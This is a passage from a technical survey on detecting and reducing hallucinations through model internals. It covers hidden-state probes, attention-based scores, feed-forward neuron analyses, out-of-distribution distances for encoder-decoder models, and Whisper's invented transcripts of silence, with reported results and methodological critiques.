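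A developer has to try several layers, and choosing the best one by its score on the test data inflates the reported result. Suppose all 32 layers have a true AUROC of 0.75, and each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The best of the 32 will score about 0.81 on average, although no layer is better than any other. In practice, the measurement errors are correlated because every layer is tested on the same answers, so the inflation is usually smaller.

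In Azaria and Mitchell's results, someone who had chosen layer 20 using only the ready-made statements would have got an accuracy of 60% and an AUROC of 0.72 on the statements OPT generated. The best layer in hindsight gave 64% and 0.76.

The solution is to choose the layer using only the training folds. The developer splits the questions into five parts, for example, and holds one out. The developer then divides the other four into answers for fitting probes at each candidate layer and answers for comparing those probes, tests the best layer's probe once on the held-out part, and repeats the process with each of the other parts held out. Token position, regularisation and the alarm threshold should be chosen the same way. All answers to one question should stay in the same part, since otherwise the probe can learn which questions are hard and appear to detect errors in answers it has never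 seen.

Recent papers differ in how they choose the probe's layer. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces facts from training data to model outputs, selects SAPLMA's layer by AUROC on a separate development set. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tries six layers and reports the best, which makes its scores on the original statements somewhat optimistic. It then keeps that layer fixed when it tests reworded versions of the same statements, so the rewording can't influence the choice.

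## Signals inside attention and feed-forward parts

An ordinary error probe reads the hidden state at the end of a block, after the updates from attention and the feed-forward part have been added together. Suppose a bank's help page in the prompt tells customers to activate a new card in the app, but the assistant writes "by phone". Attention may have failed to retrieve the relevant line, or it may have retrieved the line and a later feed-forward part may have outweighed it with something learned in training. A monitor that reads the parts separately might distinguish these cases.

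In principle, a monitor could compute everything in a block's attention and feed-forward parts from the previous block's hidden states at every position. But most probes read one position at a time, and a well-chosen measurement from inside these parts may need less training, or transfer better to new tasks, than a probe that learns from thousands of raw hidden-state values.

### How much attention goes to the source

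Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, study answers that depart from a document in the prompt. (Chuang also led the work on DoLa.) Their hypothesis is that a model is more likely to make something up when it attends to its own recent words instead of the document. For each attention head and each new token, they compute a lookback ratio:

$$\mathrm{LR} = \frac{\bar\alpha_{\text{source}}}{\bar\alpha_{\text{source}} + \bar\alpha_{\text{new}}}$$

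Here $\bar\alpha_{\text{source}}$ is the mean attention weight on the tokens of the given text, and $\bar\alpha_{\text{new}}$ is the mean weight on the tokens written so far. If they are 0.004 and 0.001, the ratio is 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.001) = 0.8.

Because the formula uses means, a long document doesn't dominate the ratio, and a head that spreads its attention evenly always gets 0.5. But the ratio then depends on the length of the answer. If a head always puts 80% of its attention on a 200-token document, the means after 20 written tokens are 0.004 for the document and 0.01 for the answer, which gives a ratio of 0.29. After 200 written tokens, the ratio is 0.8. At the first token there is no earlier answer, so *LEMON* (2026), a later paper on monitoring models through their attention maps, sets the answer's mean to zero.

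Llama 2 7B has 1,024 heads, so each token gets 1,024 ratios. The detector averages them over a span of text and feeds the averages to a logistic regression. For training data, Chuang and colleagues had the model summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from documents, and GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages. They also trained classifiers on hidden states in the same way. These are the AUROC scores, with layer 28 for the hidden states:

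| Trained on | Tested on | Marked spans: lookback | Marked spans: hidden states | 8-token windows: lookback | 8-token windows: hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Questions | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Questions | Summaries | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Summaries | Summaries | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Summaries | Questions | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

The two methods perform about equally on marked spans, each of which is wholly supported or wholly unsupported. A live monitor has no marked spans, so it must score a moving window. On moving windows, hidden states did much better on the task they were trained on, scoring 0.97. Lookback ratios did better on the other task, but their score of 0.66 is too low to be much use. The 0.97 is odd because it exceeds the same probe's score on marked spans, which should be easier. If windows from one answer fell into both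 the training and the test half, the probe may have scored well partly because it had trained on parts of the same answer.

The hypothesis also fails for some heads, where more attention to the model's own text is a sign that the answer is faithful. When a detector trained on questions used only the 100 heads where attention to the source counts most strongly in favour of an answer, its AUROC on summaries was 0.75. With the 100 most influential heads, whether that attention counted for or against the answer, it was 0.83. A fall in average attention to the source is therefore not a reliable alarm by itself.

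Chuang and colleagues also used the detector to reduce errors. The model samples eight continuations of eight tokens each, the system keeps the one with the best lookback score, and the process repeats. With a detector trained only on summaries, the share of correct summaries on a second news dataset, XSum, rose from 49.0% to 58.6%. Accuracy on document questions rose from 71.2% to 74.2%. Choosing continuations with the layer-28 probe instead gave 48.9% on XSum, so the extra sampling doesn't explain the gain.

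A text-only classifier that checks whether one passage follows from another did just as well as the lookback detector when used as a guide, scoring 59.0% and 74.2%. It had been trained on about 731,000 examples, while the lookback detector used about 1,000. These results are from 2024 and an old model, but they still suggest that a developer who already has a good text checker may gain little from reading attention.

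### Attention as a sign of uncertainty

The Lookback Lens needs labelled answers. RAUQ, a method from Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads*, does without them. It looks at how much weight each new token gives to the token just before it. In one example, Llama-3.1 8B answers a question about what Henry VIII is holding in a portrait. One head in layer 29 gives the preceding token a high weight throughout the answer, but the weight drops sharply at "falcon", which is wrong. (The correct answer is gloves and a dagger.)

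In each layer of the middle third of the model, RAUQ picks the head with the highest average weight on the preceding token. It then gives every token $i$ a confidence score that depends on the token's probability $p_i$, the selected head's weight $a_i$ and the confidence of the token before:

$$c_1 = p_1, \qquad c_i = \lambda\, p_i + (1-\lambda)\, a_i\, c_{i-1}$$

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2, the previous confidence is 0.5 and the new token has a probability of 0.9. With an attention weight of 0.8, the new token's confidence is 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50. With a weight of 0.1, it is 0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22. A drop in attention therefore lowers a token's confidence even when the model gives it a high probability, which also lowers the confidence of later tokens. The method averages $-\log c_i$ over the answer for each layer and uses the highest average.

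Vazhentsev and colleagues measure performance by the prediction rejection ratio. The ratio is 0 if discarding the most uncertain answers improves average quality no more than discarding answers at random, and 1 if it improves quality as much as possible. On Llama-3.1 8B, RAUQ averaged 0.413 over 12 datasets of questions, summaries and translations. It added 0.3% to the running time, compared with 450% for semantic entropy.

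Attention alone scores far below this result. An earlier method that uses only attention weights scored 0.069 on the same datasets, and restricting it to written tokens and to RAUQ's selected heads raised that to 0.144. The rest of the gain came with the token probabilities and the carry-over between tokens. Removing attention from the full formula often made it substantially worse, so the weights do contribute. But for instruction-tuned models, the kind that most assistants use, the researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.9, which gives attention little influence. They also replaced the token's probability with a score based on the entropy of the output.

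Vazhentsev and colleagues also compared RAUQ with detectors trained on labelled answers. The trained detectors did slightly better than RAUQ on data like their training data and much worse on other data. Similarly, in the 8-token windows of the lookback experiment, the less flexible signal transferred better.

Hoang-Xuan, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *PAS*, use attention to check descriptions of images. They want to know whether each object that a vision-language model mentions is really in the picture. Their Prelim Attention Score adds up the weights that link the object's token to everything the model has already written, and averages the total over the $H$ heads of the first block:

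$$\mathrm{PAS}_t = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{written}} \alpha_{tj}^{(h)}$$

A high score suggests that the model invented the object from its own earlier text. The score's average AUROC across three models and two sets of images was 0.850. A method that measures attention to the image reached 0.803, and two methods that read hidden states through the logit lens reached 0.719 and 0.656. The comparison doesn't include a trained probe, which is the usual way to read hidden states.

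Much of the score's success may come from a word's position in the description. The score is a total, so it tends to grow as the description gets longer, and a model may well name the obvious objects first and invent others later. Attention to the instruction, which was the same for every image, detected invented objects almost as well as the score did on one of the image sets (0.847 against 0.848). Attention to the marker at the start of the text scored 0.835. Hoang-Xuan and colleagues point out that the weights must sum to 1, so the different totals rise and fall together. This explains why the scores agree, but not which total is responsible. Testing a detector that only counts the preceding words would help show how much position matters. This seems worth doing because first-block attention entropy has also scored highly on a flawed benchmark.

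Attention to the model's own text is a sign of unreliable output in PAS but of reliable output in RAUQ. These results are compatible because PAS averages all heads over the whole description, while RAUQ uses only a few heads that normally attend to the preceding token. But an attention score depends on which heads a developer uses.

### What feed-forward parts write

The feed-forward part has no weights that point to other tokens, but its output does split into pieces. Let $u_j$ be the output of its $j$-th unit, or neuron, and let $w_j$ be the matching column of the matrix $W_2$. The whole update is then

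$$m_t = \sum_j u_j\, w_j$$

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe each neuron as a memory entry. The neuron's row of $W_1$ is a key that matches certain patterns in the text, and $w_j$ is the value the neuron adds to the layer's output when it activates. Geva and others (2022) passed these values through the model's output matrix and found that many promote a recognisable group of tokens, such as words about one topic.

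In the toy model used for the logit lens, multiplying a neuron's $w_j$ = (0, 4) by the output matrix gives 8 for "app", 4 for "account", 0 for "door" and −4 for "card". Whenever this neuron is active, its direct effect is to push the output towards "app", whether or not the help page mentions an app. Feed-forward parts are therefore a natural place to look for answers that come from training instead of the source.

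### Stored knowledge against the source

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) built a detector, *ReDeEP*, on this idea. They study retrieval-augmented generation, where a system finds relevant documents and puts them in the prompt, and focus on errors that occur even though the documents are accurate. ReDeEP uses two scores.

The external context score concerns an attention head. It takes the 10% of source tokens to which the head gives the most weight, averages their final hidden states into a vector $e$, and compares this with the final hidden state of the current token:

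$$E = \frac{e \cdot h_t^{(L)}}{\|e\|\,\|h_t^{(L)}\|}$$

The score is high when the head attends to source text that resembles what the model is writing. A low score can mean that the head attended to the wrong text, or that the information got lost later. Sun and colleagues find that later loss is the more common problem.

The parametric knowledge score concerns a feed-forward part. It compares the logit-lens readings just before and just after that part:

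$$P = \mathrm{JSD}\big(q(h_t^{(\ell-\frac12)}),\ q(h_t^{(\ell)})\big)$$

If a feed-forward part moved the toy model's state from (7, 1) to (7, 17), $P$ would be 0.34 bits and the top token would change from "door" to "app", which is the right answer there. The score measures only how far the prediction moved, so it is equally high whether stored knowledge corrected the prediction or made it wrong.

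ReDeEP sums $P$ over selected late layers and $E$ over selected heads, multiplies each total by a fitted weight, and subtracts the weighted $E$ total from the weighted $P$ total. Many of the useful heads are copying heads, which tend to carry a token's identity from one position to another. On RAGTruth, a set of human-labeled answers, 1,006 of Llama 2 7B's 1,024 heads had a higher average context score for truthful answers than for hallucinated ones.

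The paper includes SAPLMA, the hidden-state probe from Azaria and Mitchell, as a baseline. The AUROC scores were:

| Model | Dataset | ReDeEP, by token | ReDeEP, by chunk | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | RAGTruth | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Llama 2 13B | RAGTruth | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3 8B | RAGTruth | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 7B | Dolly | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 13B | Dolly | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
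| Llama 3 8B | Dolly | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

The gain over the probe is small on RAGTruth. It is large on Dolly, but mostly because the probe scored close to chance there. The chunk-level version uses attention to pair each passage of the answer with a passage of the source, then compares the two texts with a separate embedding model. Some of its advantage on Dolly may come from this text comparison, which a monitor could do without the model's internals. RAGAS, which works from the source and the answer, scored 0.73 on RAGTruth with Llama 2 7B.

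### Hallucination-associated neurons

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, go down to single neurons. They had six models answer trivia questions ten times each, and for each model they kept 1,000 questions with ten right answers and 1,000 with ten wrong ones. They then measured each neuron's share of the feed-forward update, separately for the tokens that carry the answer and for the rest:

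$$\mathrm{CETT}_j = \frac{\|u_j w_j\|}{\|m_t\|}$$

If the toy neuron with $w_j$ = (0, 4) outputs 2, it writes a vector of length 8, which is a share of 0.25 in an update of length 32. A logistic regression whose penalty sets most weights to exactly zero selects a small set of neurons, and those with positive weights are the H-Neurons.

For Llama-3.3-70B, about one neuron in 100,000 (the H-Neurons) correctly classified 82.7% of new trivia answers and 74.3% of answers to biomedical questions. An equal number of randomly chosen neurons reached 68.4% and 66.9%, so much of the signal is spread through the network. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, the 70B model's H-Neurons scored 96.7%, but those of Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.1%, below the 50.6% from random neurons. These comparisons don't show whether a few neurons do as well as a probe on the full hidden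 state.

Two replications found that the neurons predict errors but are less distinctive than their name implies. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) tested two 4-billion-parameter models. In Gemma 3 4B, four to nine neurons predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on a set of web questions. But the selected neurons were more like arbitrary members of larger groups, since 19 of the 22 they checked were strongly correlated with neurons the method had not selected. When they used a penalty that spreads weight over correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained among the top-ranked neurons.

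Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained neuron classifiers in six domains on five models. The classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 in the domain they were trained on and 0.563 in other domains. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions, so it ranked most pairs in the wrong order.

The six domains differ in task as well as subject. In one, the model classifies the sentiment of a financial phrase, and in another it judges whether a piece of code has a security flaw. Any wrong answer counts as a hallucination. The result seems to conflict with that of Gao and colleagues, who found neurons that transferred from trivia to biomedicine, but both results would make sense if the neurons transfer between kinds of short factual question and not between different kinds of task.

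### Changing the parts

Preventing errors, unlike detecting them, requires knowing whether the signal's source helps cause them. A neuron might be active before wrong answers only because obscure questions activate it, while something else causes the mistakes, so switching the neuron off would not prevent them.

An intervention, like the one that tested the tuned lens, can distinguish these cases. If changing one part changes the output, and similar changes to other parts don't have the same effect, that part influences the output. Natural errors may still arise differently, and a large artificial change can push the model into states it never reaches in normal use.

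Sun and colleagues added noise to the attention of copying heads and amplified the selected feed-forward parts. Both changes affected the probability of truthful answers more than the same changes to other heads and layers. This is evidence that the model relies on these parts for truthful answers, but repairing an answer is harder than damaging a useful part. Their repair method, AARF, strengthens the copying heads and weakens the feed-forward parts whenever a token's ReDeEP score passes a threshold. They used GPT-4o to judge the results and claim only that AARF reduces hallucinations "to a certain extent".

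Gao and colleagues multiplied the output of H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading passages, abandon a correct answer when challenged and comply with harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the neurons promote compliance in general, and that simply suppressing them isn't enough to control hallucinations.

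Suppressing the neurons did not fix hallucination in the replications. When Vaddi and Vaddi set them to zero, the hallucination rate within a domain changed by 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Cavus and colleagues found that suppression lowered Gemma's trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. Suppressing random neurons from the same layers didn't reproduce the effect, so they treat the result as support for a causal role. However, they count refusals as wrong answers. If the neurons do promote compliance, suppressing them may have turned some correct answers into refusals.

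Interventions on familiarity features have had clearer effects. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find features active on names the model can recall facts about, and others active on names it can't. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made a chat model refuse questions about well-known people and things. Strengthening a "known" feature made it invent details about ones that don't exist. Cavus and colleagues note that the features came from base models, before chat training, and still affected the chat versions.

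Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a similar arrangement in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers activated the familiar-name features for an unfamiliar person, the model made up an answer. They suggest that some ordinary hallucinations happen when a name is familiar enough to suppress the refusal but the model lacks the requested fact.

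These features respond to the name in the question, so a monitor can read them before the answer begins. A bank could use them to catch a question about a card that doesn't exist, but they would help less with false statements about its real cards.

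## Signals in encoder-decoder models

Translations, summaries and speech transcripts are easier to check than answers from a bank's assistant, because the source contains everything the output should say. Checking the assistant's answers may require the help page, knowledge of the world or both. If a German sentence describes the view from a window and its English translation praises the hotel staff, a bilingual reader can reject the translation without looking anything up. In an encoder-decoder model, the decoder can access the source only through cross-attention, so a monitor can measure how much the output depends on the source.

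### Domain shift in translation

Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German-English transformer on 1.1 million pairs of medical sentences, then tested it on medical text, software text, law, the Koran and film subtitles. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, was 61.5 on medical text and averaged 11.7 on the other domains. One of the researchers also judged 100 translations per domain without knowing which system had written them, and counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but failed to convey the source. Hallucinations made up 2% of the translations of medical text and 35% of those from the other domains.

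An older statistical system had almost the same BLEU score outside medicine, but only 4% of its translations there were hallucinations. Its faulty translations were more often garbled, which makes the errors easier for a reader to notice.

In one example, the transformer translated the German for "But be subtle about it" as a sentence about drug levels in patients with kidney problems. The source was off-domain, but the translation was ordinary medical text, so a topic detector that checked only the output would have passed it. A monitor therefore needs to examine the source or how the output relates to it.

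In *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang and Sennrich (2020) used the same data and had two native German speakers judge the output. The hallucination rate was 33–35% outside medicine and 1–2% within it. Wang and Sennrich attribute part of the problem to the decoder always receiving the correct preceding words in training, but receiving its own words in use, including any mistakes.

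To test this, they compared the probabilities that the model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. With off-domain sources, the model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After that, the two were about equally probable, so the probabilities do little to stop a decoder from continuing an unrelated medical sentence once it has begun one.

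The hallucination rate rose from 27% to 39% when the system kept 50 candidate translations during search instead of one. The extra candidates included unrelated sentences to which the model assigned a higher probability, so output probability is a doubtful sign of hallucination under domain shift. With four candidates, further training on whole translations sampled from the model reduced the rate from 33% to 26%.

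### Distance from the training data

One way to anticipate such failures is to check whether the source resembles the training data. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, average the encoder's final hidden states over the $n$ source tokens, and the decoder's over the $m$ output tokens:

$$z = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} h_j^{\text{enc}}, \qquad w = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} h_t^{\text{dec}}$$

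They then measure each average's Mahalanobis distance $d$ from the training examples. Because some texts are far from everything, they subtract the squared distance from a broad background collection, such as ordinary web pages:

$$\mathrm{RMD}(z) = d_{\text{train}}^2(z) - d_{\text{background}}^2(z)$$

Suppose one article has squared distances of 900 from the training data and 950 from the background, and another has 800 and 650. The first article is more unusual by plain distance. Subtracting the background distance from the training distance gives relative scores of −50 and 150, which correctly identify the second article as closer to general text than to the training data.

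Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a summariser on BBC news and tested whether these scores could detect articles from elsewhere. Their main baseline was perplexity, which is high when the model gives its own output a low probability. The AUROC scores were:

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | 38 news publishers | Reddit stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.91 |
| Encoder, plain distance | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
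| Encoder, relative distance | 0.83 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Decoder, plain distance | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Decoder, relative distance | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Perplexity was worse than guessing on CNN and Daily Mail articles. The summariser sometimes gave "All images are copyrighted" as its summary of a CNN story. The main baselines don't include a classifier trained on the articles' words, which might also have separated the publishers.

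For an English-French translator trained on WMT15, a standard collection of translated sentences, the relative encoder distance detected subtitles with an AUROC of 0.97 and software text with 0.96. On legal text the AUROC was only 0.39, meaning that legal sentences usually had a lower distance than in-domain test sentences. Legal text shared many words with the training data, and the model translated it better than any other off-domain set. The distance therefore failed to detect legal text as off-domain, but a monitor meant to catch bad translations would have been right to accept it.

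To decide which outputs to withhold, Ren and colleagues had people rate 400 summaries from one to five. On BBC articles, which were in-domain, perplexity had a rank correlation of 0.256 with quality, while the two relative distances had correlations of 0.015 and 0.053. Distance from the domain is therefore almost useless for identifying good in-domain summaries. Perplexity was less useful off-domain, where its correlation fell to 0.068 on summaries of chat conversations.

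The combined score is the sum of an output's percentile ranks for perplexity and decoder distance. An output at the 40th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance scores 130, and the system withholds the outputs with the highest scores first. Over all four sets of summaries, the combined score had a correlation of 0.415 with quality, compared with 0.300 for perplexity and 0.385 for decoder distance. A text-only check of whether the summary followed from the article had a correlation of 0.381. The system withheld summaries of Reddit stories and chats first, and kept nearly all the news summaries until it had withheld about 30% of all summaries.

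### Abnormal cross-attention

Translation models rarely hallucinate on familiar text, which makes detectors hard to test. In an earlier project, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins used ten existing methods to pick 3,415 suspicious translations out of 1.8 million, and professional translators labelled them. The translations came from a small German-English transformer with 77 million parameters. By one count, 118 translations are fully detached from the source, 90 are strongly but not fully detached, and 86 repeat words or phrases wrongly.

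Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, look for unusual cross-attention in these translations. They average the weights $\alpha_{tj}$ over the heads of the last decoder block and over the output tokens, which gives the share of attention that each source token receives:

$$\pi_j = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\alpha_{tj}$$

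In a hallucination, most of the attention often falls on a few irrelevant tokens, such as a full stop. The simpler of their two scores measures how much attention would have to move to make the shares equal:

$$s_{\text{even}} = \frac12 \sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big|\pi_j - \frac1n\Big|$$

For a source of four tokens, shares of (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) score 0.1, and shares of (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) score 0.6.

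The other score compares the shares with those from good translations by the same model. It uses the Wasserstein distance from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving mass at the lowest cost. Here the cost depends on how far the attention has to move along the sentence:

$$W_1(\pi, r) = \sum_{j}\Big|\sum_{i \le j}(\pi_i - r_i)\Big|$$

A translation that attends only to the first token is at distance 1 from one that attends only to the second, and at distance 3 from one that attends only to the fourth. The detector compares each translation with up to 1,000 good translations of similar length and averages the four smallest distances. The combined version uses the simpler score when that score is extremely high, and this average otherwise.

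Guerreiro and colleagues report these AUROC scores, with the false positive rate (FPR) when catching 90% of hallucinations:

| Detector | All | Fully detached | Strongly detached | Repetitive | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average log probability | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 59% |
| Attention, compared with equal shares | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 72% |
| Attention, compared with good translations | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 48% |
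| Attention, combined | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 48% |
| Source's share in the output (ALTI+) | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 66% |
| Text only: CometKiwi, a quality estimator | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 54% |
| Text only: LaBSE, a sentence encoder | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 27% |

The combined attention detector needs no labelled hallucinations and is better overall than log probability, mainly because it catches repetition. But some of its advantage may come from length. Choosing comparison translations at random instead of by length lowered the AUROC of the second attention score from 0.84 to 0.81. Guerreiro and colleagues explain that matching by length penalises outputs that are too long or short for their source. A monitor could measure this length mismatch from the text alone.

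The detector misses translations that copy the German source, because the attention then moves along the sentence normally. A string comparison would catch those copies. The detector also misses mild repetition, such as "design and design".

The 48% false positive rate applies to translations that older detectors had already flagged as suspicious, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be much lower. With a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary translations, the combined detector still caught most of the fully detached ones. The dataset may overstate recall because it contains no hallucinations that all ten older methods missed.

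### The source's share in each predicted token

Attention weights show where the decoder looks, but not how much the result affects the next token. The decoder might attend to the source and still choose a word almost entirely because of the words before it. Dale, Voita and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation*, measure this balance with a method called ALTI+. It rewrites each block's output as a sum of vectors, one for each input token, and follows their contributions through the network. If $c_{tj}$ is the share of source token $j$ in the prediction of output token $t$, the detector's score is

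$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_{tj}$$

The score is the source's share of each prediction, averaged over the translation. The rest of each prediction comes from the words already written, so a low score suggests that the translation is no longer based on its source. Averaging can hide a short invented passage. If the source's share is 0.6 for eight words and 0.1 for two invented ones, the score is 0.5, not far below the 0.6 of a sound translation.

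When catching 90% of fully detached hallucinations, ALTI+ had a precision of 67%, compared with 31% for log probability. For all hallucinations, its precision was only 12.5%. Flagging every translation would have had a precision of 9.5%, based on the 323 hallucinations that Dale and colleagues count in the dataset.

LaBSE, which converts sentences in many languages to vectors, did better. Its score is the cosine similarity between the vectors for the source and the translation, and it uses nothing from inside the translator. Its precision was 26% for all hallucinations and 70% for the fully detached ones. A classifier that checks whether each sentence follows from the other did nearly as well, although it was not designed for translation.

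LaBSE detects hallucinations well largely because it was trained on billions of sentences to pick the true translation over wrong alternatives, which is a similar task. LASER, a multilingual sentence encoder that was not trained to rank translations, had an AUROC of only 0.79, lower than that of the translator's own log probability.

These results come from one small model and one language pair. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) reports that a lightweight detector based on token contributions beat classifiers built on quality estimators or large pre-trained models, for English-Chinese and German-English. For languages LaBSE covers, it is probably still the detector to start with, because it is easy to run and works with any translator. Attention could then help with repetition, which LaBSE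 detects less well, and ALTI+ could help where no good sentence encoder exists.

Dale and colleagues also tried to replace bad translations. For each of 200 source sentences, the model generated ten alternatives with some of its units randomly switched off, and a scoring method chose the best. About 55% of the original translations were hallucinations. According to three human judges, choosing with ALTI+, LaBSE or an older quality estimator reduced the number of hallucinations by a factor of 2.5 to 3, and LaBSE did slightly better than the other two.

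The judges didn't see randomly chosen alternatives for comparison. When more than half of the first attempts have failed, a second attempt will often be better however it is chosen, so it is unclear how much the scores helped. The researchers also selected the sentences from the labelled data, so the test covers only the replacement step, whereas a deployed system would first have to find the bad translations.

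### Surprise at each layer of an encoder

An encoder used on its own has no cross-attention to inspect. It can still show whether a word looks unusual in its context, and at what depth. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *How is BERT surprised?*, tested this on BERT and two related models, RoBERTa and XLNet. They took 1,000 ordinary English sentences and fitted a normal distribution to the token vectors at each layer. A new token's surprise is its negative log likelihood:

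$$G_i = -\log p\big(h_i^{(\ell)} \mid \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell\big)$$

Apart from a constant, this is half the squared Mahalanobis distance. Summing it over tokens gives the sentence's score. On 67,000 pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences, the score from RoBERTa's layer 11 was higher for the unacceptable sentence in 83% of cases. The best layer was 9 for BERT and 6 for XLNet, and accuracy fell sharply at the last layer of all three models.

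In RoBERTa, surprisal rose by layers 3–4 for grammatical errors, such as "the cats won't eating the food", but usually only from layer 9 for errors of meaning, such as "the cats won't bake the food". But one set of meaning errors raised it early, and BERT and XLNet showed clear surprisal only for grammatical errors, so depth does not reliably indicate the type of error.

Implausible statements did not register as anomalous at any layer. One set included altered sentences such as "Prosecutors accuse sheriffs of committing a crime", with "sheriffs" replacing "defendants". RoBERTa's hidden-state score identified the normal sentence 49% of the time, while its output probabilities did so 94% of the time. The information was present in the model, but it did not move the hidden states away from those of ordinary text. Such a detector would probably also miss a false sentence about when a bank card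 becomes active.

In the lower layers, surprise mostly tracked how rare a token was, so a monitor there could also flag a correct answer because it contained an unusual product name.

### Speech recognisers that write over silence

Speech recognition offers an even simpler test. If a recording contains no speech, the transcript should be empty, and any word in it is invented. OpenAI's Whisper, a widely used encoder-decoder recogniser, often fails this test. If a bank used it to transcribe phone calls, it could transcribe a pause as words the customer never said.

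Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (*Calm-Whisper*, 2025) tested Whisper large-v3 on 8,732 short clips of city noise, and it produced text for 99.97% of them. Most of this text was trivial, since 55% of the clips were transcribed as "so", but 8.5% of the invented transcripts were longer than five tokens. A recogniser that labels stretches of audio instead of generating text word by word produced text for 13.5% of the clips.

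Output probability is again a weak safeguard. Whisper's decoder also estimates whether the audio contains speech, but *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) explains that the decoder can still assign high probability to fluent text when there is little or no evidence of speech in the audio.

The encoder's hidden states are a better warning sign. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) found that a linear boundary could separate states associated with hallucination from other states, and that the separation improved in deeper encoder layers. The method worked on both raw states and sparse autoencoder features, a small share of which carried most of the signal.

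A natural baseline is a voice activity detector, which looks for speech in the audio without using Whisper. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of only 61% for one such detector on a set of environmental sounds, so the encoder's states may well add useful information.

Aparin and colleagues also changed Whisper's internal states by shifting the autoencoder features while the model ran. This reduced the share of non-speech clips with invented text from 72.6% to 14.1% for the small model and from 86.9% to 27.3% for large-v3, but errors on real speech rose slightly.

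Wang and colleagues intervened in the decoder instead. They switched off self-attention heads by number, from 0 to 19, and found that removing heads 1, 6 and 11 together had the largest effect. They then kept those heads but retrained them on 105 hours of noise paired with empty transcripts. Word error rate (WER) is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken, measured here on clear recordings of people reading aloud:

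| Version of Whisper large-v3 | Noise clips with invented text | WER on speech |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 switched off | 24.10% | 3.57% |
| Heads 1, 6 and 11 retrained | 15.51% | 2.19% |
| Whole decoder retrained | 0.01% | 100% |

Retraining the whole decoder made it unusable for speech. Retraining only the chosen attention heads reduced the number of invented transcripts longer than five tokens from 742 to 91.

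This is a strong practical result, but weaker evidence that three heads cause the problem. The retraining covers the heads with those three numbers in all 32 decoder layers, 96 separate heads in total, and nothing in the architecture links head 1 in one layer to head 1 in the next. Wang and colleagues didn't retrain heads with three other numbers for comparison. They also report that switching off any of 12 other head numbers increased hallucination, but the starting rate was 99.97%, so the model could have hallucinated on at most three more clips.

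Whisper can also get stuck repeating a phrase, and that fault seems to arise elsewhere in the model. *Beyond Transcription* (2025) describes an experiment that replaced the outputs of decoder components with their values from clean audio, or set them to zero. Changing the cross-attention outputs substantially reduced the repetition, and one head had an especially large effect. Changing the self-attention and feed-forward outputs had no measurable effect. These findings are compatible with the results of Wang and colleagues because a loop in a transcript and words written over noise are different faults, so a monitor for one may miss the other.

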